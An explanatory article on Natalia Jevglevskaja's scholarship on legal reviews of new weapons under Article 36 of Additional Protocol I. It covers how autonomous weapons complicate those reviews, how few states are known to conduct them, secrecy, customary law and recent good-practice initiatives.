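# Natalia Jevglevskaja on gaps in state practice and proposals to strengthen weapons reviews

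## What a weapons review is and how autonomy changes it

A weapons review is a legal check that a state carries out on a new weapon or way of fighting before its armed forces adopt it. The reviewers assess whether those forces could use the weapon lawfully and, if so, under what conditions. For most states, the duty to conduct these reviews comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The treaty is part of the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.

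Natalia Jevglevskaja, an international lawyer at UNSW Sydney, has written a doctoral thesis, a book and several articles on that provision. According to her UNSW staff profile, *Dr Natalia Jevglevskaja*, she studied law in Heidelberg and Utrecht, received her doctorate from the University of Melbourne in 2018 and held a research post at the Australian Defence Force Academy. In 2024 and 2025 she also worked on a project for DARPA, the US military's research agency, about benchmarks for judging whether autonomous systems can operate in line with military values.

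Most of Jevglevskaja's work on reviews grew out of her Melbourne thesis, *States' weapons review obligations under Article 36*. An article that UNSW's *Select Publications* lists as "Weapons Review Obligation under Customary International Law" came out the same year, and Cambridge University Press published the revised thesis in 2021 as *International Law and Weapons Review*. In the book's acknowledgements, she thanks legal and defence officers in eleven countries for interviews and conversations, which are important because states keep most of their paperwork on the subject secret. Her shortest treatment of autonomous weapons is *Same but Different*, a January 2024 post on Articles of War, the blog of the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point. It began as a talk at a 2023 conference held by the Israeli military's legal branch.

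### The text of Article 36

When a state party studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare", it must determine whether using it would break the protocol, or any other international rule that binds the state, "in some or all circumstances". Some treaties ban or limit particular weapons, such as chemical weapons and landmines. But Jevglevskaja points out that most weapons in arsenals fall only under general rules, such as the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. These rules are abstract, and someone has to apply them to a specific weapon.

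The provision seems to have had no real precedent in treaty law. Jevglevskaja (2021), in *Legal Review of New Weapons*, compared it with thirteen earlier instruments and found none that resembled it. She names Germany and the United Kingdom as the main states behind it and suggests that a German regulation in force since 1961 may have been the model.

The duty to review weapons falls on each state party to the protocol, of which Jevglevskaja counts 174. Other states have this duty only if it is part of customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states generally. A customary rule requires both widespread state practice and *opinio juris*, a state's belief that the law requires what it is doing. In *Weapons Review Obligation under Customary International Law*, the book's chapter on the question, Jevglevskaja (2021) finds too little of either to establish such a rule. She also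 rejects the weaker claim that custom requires a review only before a weapon is fielded.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes the opposite view in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), reasoning that a state forbidden to use illegal weapons must, to act in good faith, find out which weapons are illegal. Russell Buchan, an international lawyer at the University of Reading, also sees problems with the argument from custom. But in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026), he argues that the general obligation to respect and ensure respect for the law of armed conflict still requires states to review weapons before fielding them. Both arguments are sensible about what a careful state would do, but neither provides evidence of the state practice that Jevglevskaja looked for and did not find.

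In chapter 4 of *Interpreting Article 36*, Jevglevskaja (2021) broadly interprets what states must review. It includes technology that a state designs, or in certain circumstances merely uses, to injure people or damage objects. A "method" is the way forces use a weapon, along with tactics and procedures that they adopt on a structural basis. "New" covers the latest technology, anything new to the state's arsenal, such as a second-hand missile it has bought, and old systems whose use or effects the state has altered. Weapons not meant to kill also need review, since a weapon meant only to wound may well kill.

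The law of armed conflict defines an "attack" as an act of violence. Jevglevskaja warns that if states interpret "attack" narrowly, some cyber tools will go unreviewed, however devastating their consequences.

The article's duty to review a weapon applies from the first study of the idea to entry into service. The ICRC advises states that make weapons to review them at the design stage, again as prototypes appear, and in any case before signing a production contract. Buchan adds that a review at the exploratory stage can be fairly light.

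Everyone agrees that a weapons review should apply the treaty and customary law of armed conflict, but opinions differ on human rights law. In the fifth chapter, *Interpretation of Article 36*, Jevglevskaja (2021) doubts that adding human rights law would protect anyone better than the law of armed conflict already does. Buchan includes it, and the phrase "any other rule of international law", read literally, supports him. He gives the example of an AI system for mass surveillance of a city, which raises questions about the right to privacy. Jevglevskaja's chapter has separate headings for the rights to life, to freedom from torture, and to health, but not for privacy, so privacy looks like the harder case for her position.

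The article does not set out who should conduct the review or how. Jevglevskaja concludes that each state may choose the form and procedure and that the law does not require a permanent body, although states that regularly build or buy weapons need some coherent internal approach. The ICRC goes further and infers that states need a formal procedure with a standing mechanism. Buchan agrees with Jevglevskaja on this point and would accept an ad hoc committee or a single official with the right expertise.

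### From proposed purchase to decision

If a defence ministry wants to buy a foreign artillery shell, the ICRC's guide would have the purchasing office notify the reviewers while it is still studying the offer and before it signs anything. The buyer cannot rely on the manufacturer's word that the shell is lawful, or on a review by the selling country. Its own reviewers need data on the shell's intended targets, accuracy, failure rate, the area it covers, the wounds it causes, and its effects on the surrounding soil and water.

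The legal analysis then follows a fairly settled order. Damian Copeland, a colonel and senior lawyer in the Australian Defence Force, sets out four steps in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024):

1. Decide whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare under the state's own definition.
2. Check whether any treaty or customary rule that binds the state prohibits or restricts this particular kind of weapon, as the law does with poison and blinding lasers.
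3. If no such rule applies, test the weapon against the general prohibitions on superfluous injury, unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate effects.
4. Apply any national policy that is stricter than the law.

Reviewers judge the normal or expected use. They need not imagine every possible abuse, because a soldier can misuse almost any weapon.

A review can end in approval, refusal or something in between. If the shell has a very wide destructive radius, forces may struggle to use it lawfully against a target in a crowded town. The reviewers can then approve it with a condition, which goes into the rules of engagement, or send it back for modification. In the ICRC's view, an outright finding of illegality should legally prevent the purchase. New evidence about how the shell performs reopens the review.

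A legal review of a simple weapon can be quick. Rain Liivoja, a law professor who helped supervise Jevglevskaja's thesis, gives the example of an anti-personnel mine in another post of the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series*. Because the device is simple and the treaty definition is short, he thinks even rudimentary legal advice at the time of purchase might be enough, but he does not think the same of autonomous weapons.

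### Why the operator no longer settles the matter

Nearly everything in that procedure belongs to weapons law, the rules on whether a weapon is unlawful in itself. A rocket that nobody can aim at a military target is unlawful under these rules regardless of what it hits. Targeting law governs particular attacks, so a soldier can still commit a crime with a lawful weapon such as a rifle. Targeting law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, to refrain from attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage (proportionality), and to take feasible precautions.

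Reviewers have traditionally not considered targeting law. Jevglevskaja explains in the Lieber Institute post that they may presume the weapon's operator will obey the targeting rules, because they cannot foresee every situation in which the weapon will be used. A legal adviser advises the commander on those rules later, once there is a specific target.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human action, though states have not agreed on a formal definition. Jevglevskaja argues that the presumption fails for such a system because the operator may not know when or where it will strike, and without those facts cannot judge whether a particular strike is proportionate. The analysis therefore has to take place earlier, in the weapons review, before anyone deploys the system. This is hard because targeting law requires judgements about value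 and context, and reviewers must make them without knowing the circumstances of each strike.

Her example is a system that attacks hostile ships, which it recognises by a set of defined characteristics. During testing it classifies friendly fishing boats as hostile because they share some of those characteristics. The system might well pass under weapons law alone, since its munitions may be ordinary and they hit what it aims at, but the problem is how it chooses targets. The reviewers could require an additional friend-or-foe identification system, or require a human to step in before any engagement.

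This hypothetical case is a favourable one because testing reveals the fault. Had the testers used only warships and tankers, the reviewers would have seen no reason to restrict the system. Buchan lists other conditions that might suit such a system, such as purely defensive use, stable and predictable surroundings, or direct human control throughout. If no condition is both feasible and adequate, the reviewers may have to reject the system.

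The break with ordinary reviews may be less sharp than Jevglevskaja's wording suggests. In its 2006 guide, the ICRC had already told reviewers to consider proportionality as far as a weapon's foreseeable effects allowed. Reviewers also still have to presume, more narrowly, that commanders will respect the limits the review has set, because a restriction works only if someone follows it. Buchan builds on this by treating the review as guidance for the commander. He imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed in good weather, but much worse on rough ground in the rain. The commander would use the reviewers' findings as a checklist and decide whether the day's conditions meet it.

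Australia has tried to turn the idea into procedure. Copeland's Lieber Institute post describes a "functional review", an extra step that checks whether the software can perform its targeting functions in compliance with targeting law. Reviewers identify the rules that govern each function, then test it in realistic scenarios with varied terrain, weather and tactical situations. A system that passes in one setting might fail in another. In March 2024 Copeland expected the Australian military to try out the step over the following one to two years.

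### Components, testing and change

Unlike a missile, which is more or less one object, an autonomous system combines sensors, software and a vehicle, and reviewers have to decide how much of it to examine. Jevglevskaja's Lieber Institute post says that states that take reviews seriously all examine capabilities meant to injure people or damage objects, so autonomy concerns them most where it helps to find, select or engage a target. Self-repair software concerns them less. But she thinks it is a mistake to examine only the targeting software, because a weapon with a good recognition program can still miss if its platform is unstable or its sensor is poor.

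Whether weapons reviews should cover decision-support software is disputed. This software detects and ranks targets, and a human decides whether to fire. Jevglevskaja thinks it may be "cavalier" to leave such software unreviewed, particularly in a complex system where several programs feed into one another. Others reply that it depends on the scope of the state's review process, and that decision-support software falls outside a process that covers only "weapons" and not "means and methods of warfare". The United States, which is not a party to the protocol, limits its reviews to weapons and weapon systems.

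For a state bound by Article 36 that reply is weak, because the text includes "means" and "methods". Buchan defines a means of warfare as equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability without being a weapon itself. He includes Lavender and Gospel, even though humans make the final decisions, because Israel has used them in Gaza to suggest people and buildings as targets. He excludes software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. The practical side is far from settled. HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026) records that the ICRC brought lawyers, soldiers and engineers together in Kyiv in April 2026 to discuss, among other things, what decision-support tools mean for legal reviews.

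Testing is another problem, because a review is only as good as the evidence about how the weapon behaves, and some systems keep learning. Jevglevskaja considers systems that acquire new behaviours much harder to test than those that only improve at existing ones. Buchan adds that developers often cannot explain why a neural network acts as it does, so a good record of distinguishing combatants from civilians may be "more luck than judgement". Training data may be biased or artificial. An enemy may also change how objects look so that the system mistakes a school bus for a military transport.

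States must also decide when a changed system counts as new. Jevglevskaja would let a legal adviser near the front handle small software updates, provided the system's behaviour stays within what the earlier review covered. If the weapon's effects have changed, that adviser probably can't assess it, having neither the manufacturer's documents nor a specialist in algorithms to ask. Buchan would require a new review after a material change, such as modifying software that defends a state's own network so that it pursues attackers into theirs. Making a drone lighter would not require one. He rejects continuous review, though Australia comes closer to it by monitoring systems throughout their service.

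Buchan's rule is easier to follow, but somebody has to notice the material change, and a learning system may change without anyone deciding that it should, so some monitoring in service seems hard to avoid. Jevglevskaja does not resolve what should happen when a change is too large for the adviser on the spot to handle, but the situation is urgent and there may be no time to call in the regular reviewers.

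## How many states review weapons, and how little they disclose

No international body checks whether states review their weapons. Some governments wanted an international mechanism to assess new weapons when Additional Protocol I was being drafted, but the idea won little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*. Each state is now responsible for reviewing its own weapons, and anyone counting the states that do so has to rely on official statements, questionnaires and conversations. Jevglevskaja did this for the introduction to her 2021 book and counted at least twenty.

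### Where the figure of twenty comes from

Several of the twenty states were identified in meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose members have also held talks on autonomous weapons.

| States | Why Jevglevskaja includes them |
|---|---|
| Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom, the United States | They had confirmed to the ICRC by 2006 that they had a national mechanism |
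| Austria, Canada, New Zealand, Switzerland | She interviewed their reviewing authorities |
| Argentina, Denmark, Mexico | They indicated, in CCW discussions of unexploded munitions, that they respect Article 36 |
| Finland, Italy, Russia | They asserted in the CCW talks on autonomous weapons that they comply |
| Israel | It presented its approach to reviews in the same setting in 2016 |

The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, which leaves 18 of its 174 parties, or about 10 per cent, known to review weapons. Jevglevskaja thinks it reasonable to assume that most states have no review mechanism, partly because some governments have said in the UN talks that they doubt reviews are much use.

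Her January 2024 post for the Lieber Institute says that about 20 of the 174 parties review weapons, as do three non-parties, the United States, Israel and Türkiye. Read literally, that adds two parties and one non-party to the book's total. But the post doesn't list the parties, so "about 20" may just be rounding, and it cites no source for Türkiye. Türkiye would be an important addition. Copeland's doctoral thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, cites a 2021 UN report that Libyan government forces had used a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. Copeland calls this the first recorded use of an autonomous weapon in armed conflict.

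A more recent count is hard to find. Buchan wrote in 2026 that fewer than 20 countries are known to review weapons, but cited a 2019 article. The only non-parties on Buchan's list are Israel and the United States. Gilles Giacca, a legal adviser at the ICRC, estimated 15 to 20 at a 2016 meeting in Sanremo, which the ICRC's *Legal review of new weapons* (2016) summarises. The estimate has barely changed in ten years, but it is not clear that anyone has recounted since Jevglevskaja did.

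### What the evidence is worth

The evidence is stronger for some of the twenty states than for others. Jevglevskaja spoke to the people responsible for reviews in Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland, which is decent evidence that reviewers there exist and are active. The interviews also added four states that were missing from the ICRC's list. Her acknowledgements thank officers in eleven countries, so she presumably talked to officials from some of the other states.

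The evidence is weakest for Argentina, Mexico, Russia, Italy and Finland, because each only told other governments that it follows Article 36. Readers can't easily check the sources for Finland, which is an audio recording of a conference session, or Mexico, which is a document in Jevglevskaja's own possession. A government is unlikely to announce that it ignores part of a treaty that binds it, and one that doesn't want a new treaty on autonomous weapons has a further reason to say that its existing reviews work well. Jevglevskaja, who attended the March 2019 session, remarks that a lay listener could easily have concluded that most of the governments in the room reviewed their weapons conscientiously. Without these five, fifteen states remain, and thirteen of them are parties to the protocol, or about 7 per cent of all its parties.

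The fullest evidence comes from nine states that answered a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI): the United States, New Zealand, Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Switzerland, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) summarised the answers in *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*. Some answers give a few details of actual reviews. Sweden's reviewing body handles two or three weapons a year. The Dutch commission has attached conditions to nearly everything it has considered, rewrote one opinion extensively in 2015, and has reviewed a method of warfare only once. Switzerland acknowledged that it did not review weapons systematically before 2007, and New Zealand that it had started keeping an internal record of its reviews only within the previous decade.

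Even so, this evidence comes from officials describing their own procedures. Interviews and questionnaires can establish that a state has reviewers, but not whether every new weapon reached them, whether they had honest test data, or whether they ever stopped a purchase the armed forces badly wanted.

An exchange in the US Congress shows how a researcher who interviews only one official could overestimate how many weapons are reviewed. In hearings published in 1974, an official named Aldrich told a House subcommittee that a weapon needed clearance from the military's lawyers before it could go into production. General Prugh, the military legal adviser to the Secretary of the Army, called this "substantially correct". But he added that it would be "less than candid" to leave the impression that every weapon under development went to the lawyers, and said that they did not get such work often.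 The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) reproduces the exchange in a footnote to its reply to SIPRI. The Pentagon introduced a formal procedure in October 1974, and coverage has presumably improved since.

The count also doesn't measure how many states comply with the law. The United States told SIPRI that it has no single, formal "review mechanism". Its army, navy and air force each have their own rules, and lawyers give their opinions as part of a larger purchasing process. Yet the country appears on every list, and rightly so. Jevglevskaja concludes that Article 36 does not require a permanent body, so a small state that buys a new rifle every fifteen years could meet its obligation with a careful memo from a ministry lawyer and never be counted. The 10 per cent is therefore the share of parties that outsiders know to have some process. The share that complies with Article 36 could be higher,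 if states that disclose nothing review weapons informally, or lower, if states with a process on paper neglect it.

### What states disclose

Much less public information is available about how states review weapons than about whether they do, and even less about what they concluded on particular weapons.

Jevglevskaja describes Israel's 2016 statement as the first time it publicly presented its approach to weapons reviews. The statement mostly establishes that reviews take place. In the passage that Buchan quotes, Israel calls reviews the best way for a state to make sure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not say who reviews a new weapon or when.

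Denmark and Argentina both told a CCW expert group in 2005 that they respected Article 36, but Denmark has since disclosed more. In 2018 its defence ministry released its regulation on reviews, which is in Danish and sets out what officials are supposed to do before the armed forces adopt a weapon. The regulation doesn't show whether officials comply, but it provides a written standard to hold them to. The nine states in the SIPRI compendium have disclosed about as much about their procedures, or in some cases more.

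Ministries mostly keep their conclusions about particular weapons internal, though Boulanin and Verbruggen found that practice differs between countries. Sweden seems the most open of the nine, since its principle of public access lets people request the record of decisions and any unclassified documents. New Zealand's freedom-of-information law may also give the public access to some files. Germany decides on disclosure case by case. Belgium does not classify its reviews but shows them only to people who need to know, and the Netherlands applies the same test to its government employees. The United States classifies its records.

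A few American conclusions have become public anyway. During the First World War, the Army's lawyers found new armour-piercing ammunition lawful, although an official history records that pilots hesitated to use it because they feared what the Germans would do to them if they were captured. In 1988 the Army published a memorandum that treated lasers as lawful weapons against people. The Pentagon's law of war manual describes a 2013 review that supported the view that expanding bullets are not inherently inhumane. All three conclusions favoured the weapon, and a ministry has little reason to publicise one that did not. The laser memorandum also shows why outsiders might want to see such conclusions early, since in 1995 states adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently.

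States disclose even less about how they review autonomous weapons. Copeland found that many states had called for a voluntary exchange of good practice, but none had publicly disclosed its own approach to reviewing these systems. That has changed a little, since Copeland has now described an extra step that Australia planned to try. The United States also published a directive in 2012 that requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons and, for some of them, approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive specifies who must approve these weapons, but not how a lawyer should judge whether the software can distinguish a soldier from a civilian.

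### Reasons for secrecy

The U.S. Department of Defense gives three reasons for keeping its reviews from the public. Lawyers give their advice in confidence as part of the government's internal deliberations, and the reviews may contain manufacturers' trade secrets or information classified to protect national security. The Netherlands gives similar reasons, saying that its opinions include operational details and data that belong to manufacturers. At the Sanremo meeting, Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov of the Russian Association of International Law said that some states fear reviews could compromise their arms exports, but argued that reviews are also in those states' interest because they build confidence.

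These are reasonable grounds for withholding a review of a particular missile, which might reveal its range or failure rate. They are much weaker when applied to the review procedure, since a list of committee members and deadlines gives an enemy very little. The Pentagon seems to agree, since its reply to SIPRI lists seven public directives, regulations and manuals that deal with reviews. Even reviews of individual weapons are not completely secret. American military lawyers often share them with colleagues in other services, and when the United States exports a system, it can give the buyer some information from the review.

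Article 36 obliges a party to "determine" whether a weapon would be unlawful but does not require it to publish anything. The nearest thing to a disclosure rule comes from the ICRC's commentary on the protocol. According to a passage reproduced in the ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, states must establish internal procedures, and other parties "can ask to be informed" about them. The ICRC ties this to Article 84 of the protocol. Even on this reading, the right belongs to other governments, not to journalists or citizens, and covers only the procedure. The ICRC has pressed states to share their processes but "not necessarily the outcomes", so a state can meet the ICRC's expectations without publishing any conclusions.

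### Does customary law require reviews?

Jevglevskaja counts 22 states outside the protocol, including India, Pakistan, Iran, Israel, Türkiye and the United States. Several of them make or buy weapons on a very large scale, so it matters whether customary international law binds them.

In *Weapons Review Obligation under Customary International Law*, Jevglevskaja writes that a customary rule mirroring Article 36 would need "extensive and virtually uniform" practice of reviewing weapons from the earliest stage of acquisition, as well as *opinio juris*. Twenty states out of nearly two hundred is far from uniform. Eighteen of the twenty have promised by treaty to conduct reviews, so their reviews show little about what they think custom requires.

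Israeli military lawyers make this last point in *Identifying Customary LOAC in Practice* (2023), a blog post based on a talk by Colonel Katzir. (LOAC is the law of armed conflict.) They quote the UN's International Law Commission, which holds that complying with a treaty does not by itself count as accepting a customary rule. The practice of states outside the treaty would be better evidence, but those states may act for other reasons, such as domestic legislation. The lawyers write that Israel reviews weapons because it is good policy. They were giving their own views, not their government's, but the remark fits the 2016 statement, which praises reviews without calling them a customary duty.

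The U.S. Department of Defense says more bluntly that reviews are a "best practice" and that a state does not violate customary law by failing to conduct one. Much like Jevglevskaja, it reasons that Article 36 was new when states adopted it and that few of them seem to have acted on it since. As evidence, it cites the ICRC's list of nine states and a 2009 book by William Boothby, which observed that relatively few states were believed to have review systems.

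Boothby is a slightly awkward source for this point, because he is also one of the main authorities for the opposing view. The Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (2023) cites him, along with an expert manual on air and missile warfare, for the view that customary law requires states to review weapons, though the duty is narrower than the one in Article 36. The version that Jevglevskaja examines would require a review only before a state fields a weapon, not while the state is still studying or developing it. She rejects that version too, again for lack of practice and *opinio juris*. The disagreement seems to be friendly, since Boothby wrote the foreword to her book.

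The narrower duty is more plausible than the full one because it demands less, though how much less depends on what counts as a review. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, thought that a state did not need a formal review before using a cyber tool and that advice from the commander's legal adviser was enough. If so, many more states might already be complying with the supposed rule. But a conversation between a commander and a lawyer leaves little record, so it is harder to prove that states observe this lighter duty than a duty to conduct formal reviews.

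Buchan tries two other arguments for a customary obligation. The first addresses the Baxter paradox, which is that when nearly every state has joined a treaty, few are left whose conduct could show that a rule exists independently of it. International courts have sometimes treated very wide membership as evidence of custom in itself, and the argument is stronger if successive treaties repeat the rule. Over 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, and Buchan also finds a review obligation in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned certain explosive bullets. That reading is in tension with Jevglevskaja's conclusion that Article 36 had no real precedent. Buchan also sees two problems with the argument: most parties probably don't comply, and the non-parties that do review weapons don't claim that custom requires them to.

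The second route, which Buchan endorses, derives a duty to review weapons from the general duty to respect and ensure respect for the law of armed conflict. Buchan agrees with Jevglevskaja that it would be "fallacious" to treat this review duty as identical to the one in Article 36, since the derived duty applies only before fielding and covers only the law of armed conflict.

This argument has the advantage of not requiring separate evidence that states review weapons, because the general duty is already accepted law. But it deduces a specific procedure from a broad principle, and the Israeli lawyers object to that method. In their view, states settle the content of a customary rule through what they do and believe, and scholars may not fill in the details by reasoning. Buchan could reply that the general duty is also in the Geneva Conventions of 1949, and that treaties need interpreting.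 This reply helps only partly, because the text refers to respect for the conventions themselves, while the main rules on weapons are found elsewhere. Buchan therefore still needs the broader customary version of the duty for states outside the protocol.

### What silence can prove

All of this rests on evidence that states mostly control, so it matters whether secrecy has distorted the picture.

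Jevglevskaja's count of "at least" twenty states is probably at least a little low. Israel had presented nothing in public before 2016, and the ICRC's 2006 list left out Austria, Canada and New Zealand. Other states may well review weapons without disclosing it. But for a majority of the 174 parties to be reviewing weapons, about seventy more would have to be doing so without disclosing it, which is hard to believe. Her assumption that most states have no mechanism looks fairly safe.

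Secrecy matters less for customary law than the lack of *opinio juris*. Secret reviews do little to create custom, which develops from conduct that other states can see and respond to. But a state could supply *opinio juris* without disclosing its reviews, by declaring that it considers itself bound by custom to review its weapons. The United States has declared that it does not consider itself bound in this way.

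Missing evidence doesn't prove that there is no customary duty, either. The Israeli lawyers warn that inaction counts as practice only if it is deliberate, and a defence ministry that has never thought about reviews hasn't taken a position on whether the law requires them. They also complain that documents can mislead, writing that the ICRC's study of customary law cites an Israeli "manual" that was only a training booklet, now long out of use. A Belgian officer at the same conference described a similar case. The cautious version of Jevglevskaja's conclusion is therefore that nobody has yet shown that a customary duty exists. That is enough for her purposes, since whoever asserts the rule has to prove it. The evidence most likely to change the answer would come from states outside the treaty. A clear statement from India or Türkiye that custom obliges it to review weapons would support Boothby's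 side more than another dozen published procedures from states that Article 36 already binds.

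## Uneven capacity and proposals for shared methods

Some governments that don't review their weapons may not see the point, but others lack the people or money to do it. During UN talks on autonomous weapons, the Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka (2023) agreed that legal reviews were important but warned that they would need "considerable human and financial resources". Even states that do conduct reviews have had no common method. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, wrote that this gap, along with limited state practice, made reviews less useful for autonomous weapons. Researchers and a few governments have since tried to write down what good reviewers do, and Jevglevskaja has co-written some of this work.

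### What a review system needs

In her January 2024 post for the Lieber Institute, Jevglevskaja lists what can slow a review even when the weapon is fairly simple. Several departments take part in buying weapons, and someone has to coordinate them. The reviewers must find the right specialists, apply internal policies, obtain approvals and document their work. Military staff also change posts regularly, so an office can lose an experienced reviewer and much of what that person knew.

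Jevglevskaja doesn't describe a particular ministry, but Germany's arrangements give an idea of what it takes to deal with these problems. According to *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015), Germany set up a permanent steering group in its defence ministry in March 2005, under the branch for international and operational law. Other relevant directorates, such as equipment, planning and strategy, send representatives, who can propose projects for review and find specialists for the lawyers. A separate team follows each product throughout its life cycle and keeps the technical knowledge available. These arrangements should help with coordination and reduce the effects of staff rotation, but it takes a large ministry to staff them, and the steering group can only make recommendations.

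Testing adds to the cost. For an autonomous weapon, engineers have to test the sensors and the software separately and then the system as a whole. If the weapon relies on satellites or ground radar, they may also have to work out what happens when those fail. Some programs are so long that a dedicated team has to test them while programmers are still writing them. Boulanin, a researcher at SIPRI, thought in 2015 that only a limited number of states could afford such assessments on their own.

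### Buying a weapon without the test data

Jevglevskaja argues that states able to develop or buy autonomous weapons "should equally have the means to appropriately review" them. This is convincing for a state that develops its own, since it already employs or pays the engineers who test them, but less so for a state that buys them.

Suppose a small state wants to buy a munition that circles over an area and attacks tanks it recognises. The manufacturer advertises a recognition rate of 95 per cent. The state's reviewers would need to know which tanks the manufacturer used in its tests, in what terrain and weather, and how often the software mistook a tractor for a tank. The manufacturer may treat those results as a trade secret. Another army that has tested the same munition may not help either. Boulanin notes that states may hesitate to share their results for fear of liability, and he expects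 the programming code to remain highly classified.

A buyer with enough money can solve part of this problem. Its bargaining power is greatest before it signs, so it can make access to the test data a condition of the contract. It can also pay the manufacturer to run further tests to an agreed standard, or use computer simulations. The United States sends a military adviser to the manufacturer to check that the testing meets the standard. But a manufacturer is presumably less willing to admit an adviser from a country that places small orders.

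The claim also depends on the assumption that a state that can afford to buy the weapon can afford to test it. That was a fair assumption when a few large companies made advanced weapons and sold them at very high prices. HLS PILAC records, however, that in Kyiv in April 2026 the ICRC's experts discussed "decentralized innovation ecosystems" and the growing role of non-traditional actors in making weapons. A brigade might buy a cheap drone with target-recognition software from a small workshop, but testing that software properly could cost far more than the drone.

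Jevglevskaja's claim therefore describes what the law requires of buyers better than what they can do. Article 36 makes no exception for states with small budgets, and a state that can't get enough evidence about a weapon has no basis for approving it. It could still buy a simpler weapon, or restrict this one's use to conditions in which it has seen reliable results.

### From Stockholm to Geneva

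SIPRI made an early case for cooperation after a two-day seminar in Stockholm in September 2015, which the German foreign ministry funded. Officials from France, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States discussed their reviews under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but bars them from revealing who said it. Boulanin concluded that the cost of testing gave states a strong reason to work together, perhaps within military alliances, on methods for testing autonomous functions. States could keep individual reviews secret and still describe their procedures, which would help others set up their own.

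He also wanted to find out why so many states had no formal process. Some might not know about the duty, some might lack money or experts, and some might have no arms industry and trust the seller's review. These problems need different remedies, and a list of good practices would most help states that already want to conduct reviews.

The UK held a larger forum on weapons reviews the same year. Fourteen states attended, and some sessions were open to academics, purchasing teams and the defence industry, according to the UK government (2016).

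The Australian-led project that followed started from what governments had already put in writing. Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski describe the method in Articles of War's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024). The researchers read every written submission that states had made to the UN talks on autonomous weapons between 2013 and 2023, along with some from other participants such as the ICRC and the European Union. They found that positions on legal reviews had barely developed in that time. But they could sort the material into six themes:

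- the nature of the duty to review weapons
- the standards for reviewing autonomous weapons
- how reviews relate to other forms of regulation
- transparency and information sharing
- modifications that require another review
- the independence of reviewers

From these themes they drew 18 more practical points for discussion. The Australian Defence Force put them to an expert meeting in Sydney on 28–30 March 2023, where state representatives, academics and people from industry refined and expanded them into 30 "elements of possible good practice". According to an article in The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot*, the meeting concluded that better transparency and information sharing were key to getting more states to review weapons.

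The elements have some practical basis because they draw on the experience of states that review weapons, including some that have already adapted their process to autonomy. But Sanders and Cavdarski call the list "still nascent", and its growth from 18 points to 30 shows only that participants had more to add, which isn't evidence of wider agreement. The process also collected opinions about good reviews without measuring whether reviewers who follow the list catch more unlawful weapons.

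Copeland chaired a second meeting in Sydney on 16–18 April 2024. Wolf, Sanders and colleagues (2024) report in *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that experts came from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. On the first day, government experts explained how their countries review weapons. The wider discussion then covered definitions, the security of autonomous systems, the role of industry and how reviews fit with other processes. Participants also discussed the elements of good practice, which the organisers dealt with separately from the meeting report.

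The third meeting took place in Geneva on 10–11 March 2025. The Australian government convened it with the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, and its stated aim was to improve state practice through voluntary sharing. Government experts again presented their national practices on the first day, according to the meeting's report, *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The participants also considered how the ICRC, civil society and academics were supporting national reviews.

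Jevglevskaja's role varied. The University of Queensland's *Research Papers* page gives the authors of the first three documents in this table.

| Document | Authors | Jevglevskaja's role |
|---|---|---|
| Study of state submissions (two versions, 2023) | Cavdarski, Sanders, Liivoja | Not an author |
| Report of the Sydney meeting, March 2023 | Goussac, Jevglevskaja, Liivoja, Sanders | Co-author |
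| Report of the Sydney meeting, April 2024 | Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja, Jevglevskaja, Goussac | Co-author |
| Report of the Geneva meeting, March 2025 | Authors from several institutions | Unconfirmed, though UNSW Sydney is among the affiliations listed |
| *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons* | Copeland, Goussac, Jevglevskaja, Liivoja, Sanders, Wolf | Co-developer |

The meeting reports summarise participants' discussions, so the views in them aren't necessarily Jevglevskaja's own. *Good Practices* should be a better guide to what the six developers jointly recommend.

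### The Good Practices document

In Articles of War's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja described *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons* as forthcoming. It is unclear whether it has come out since. The University of Queensland's list of the group's reports stops at 2024. But the group's podcast, *Law and the Future of War*, moved from the university to the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security in July 2024, so the institute may also publish newer reports.

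The delay would not be unusual. The ICRC was already updating its 2006 guide in 2016 to help states share procedures and best practices. In April 2024 an ICRC official still described the new edition as upcoming, according to UNODA (2024), the UN's disarmament office.

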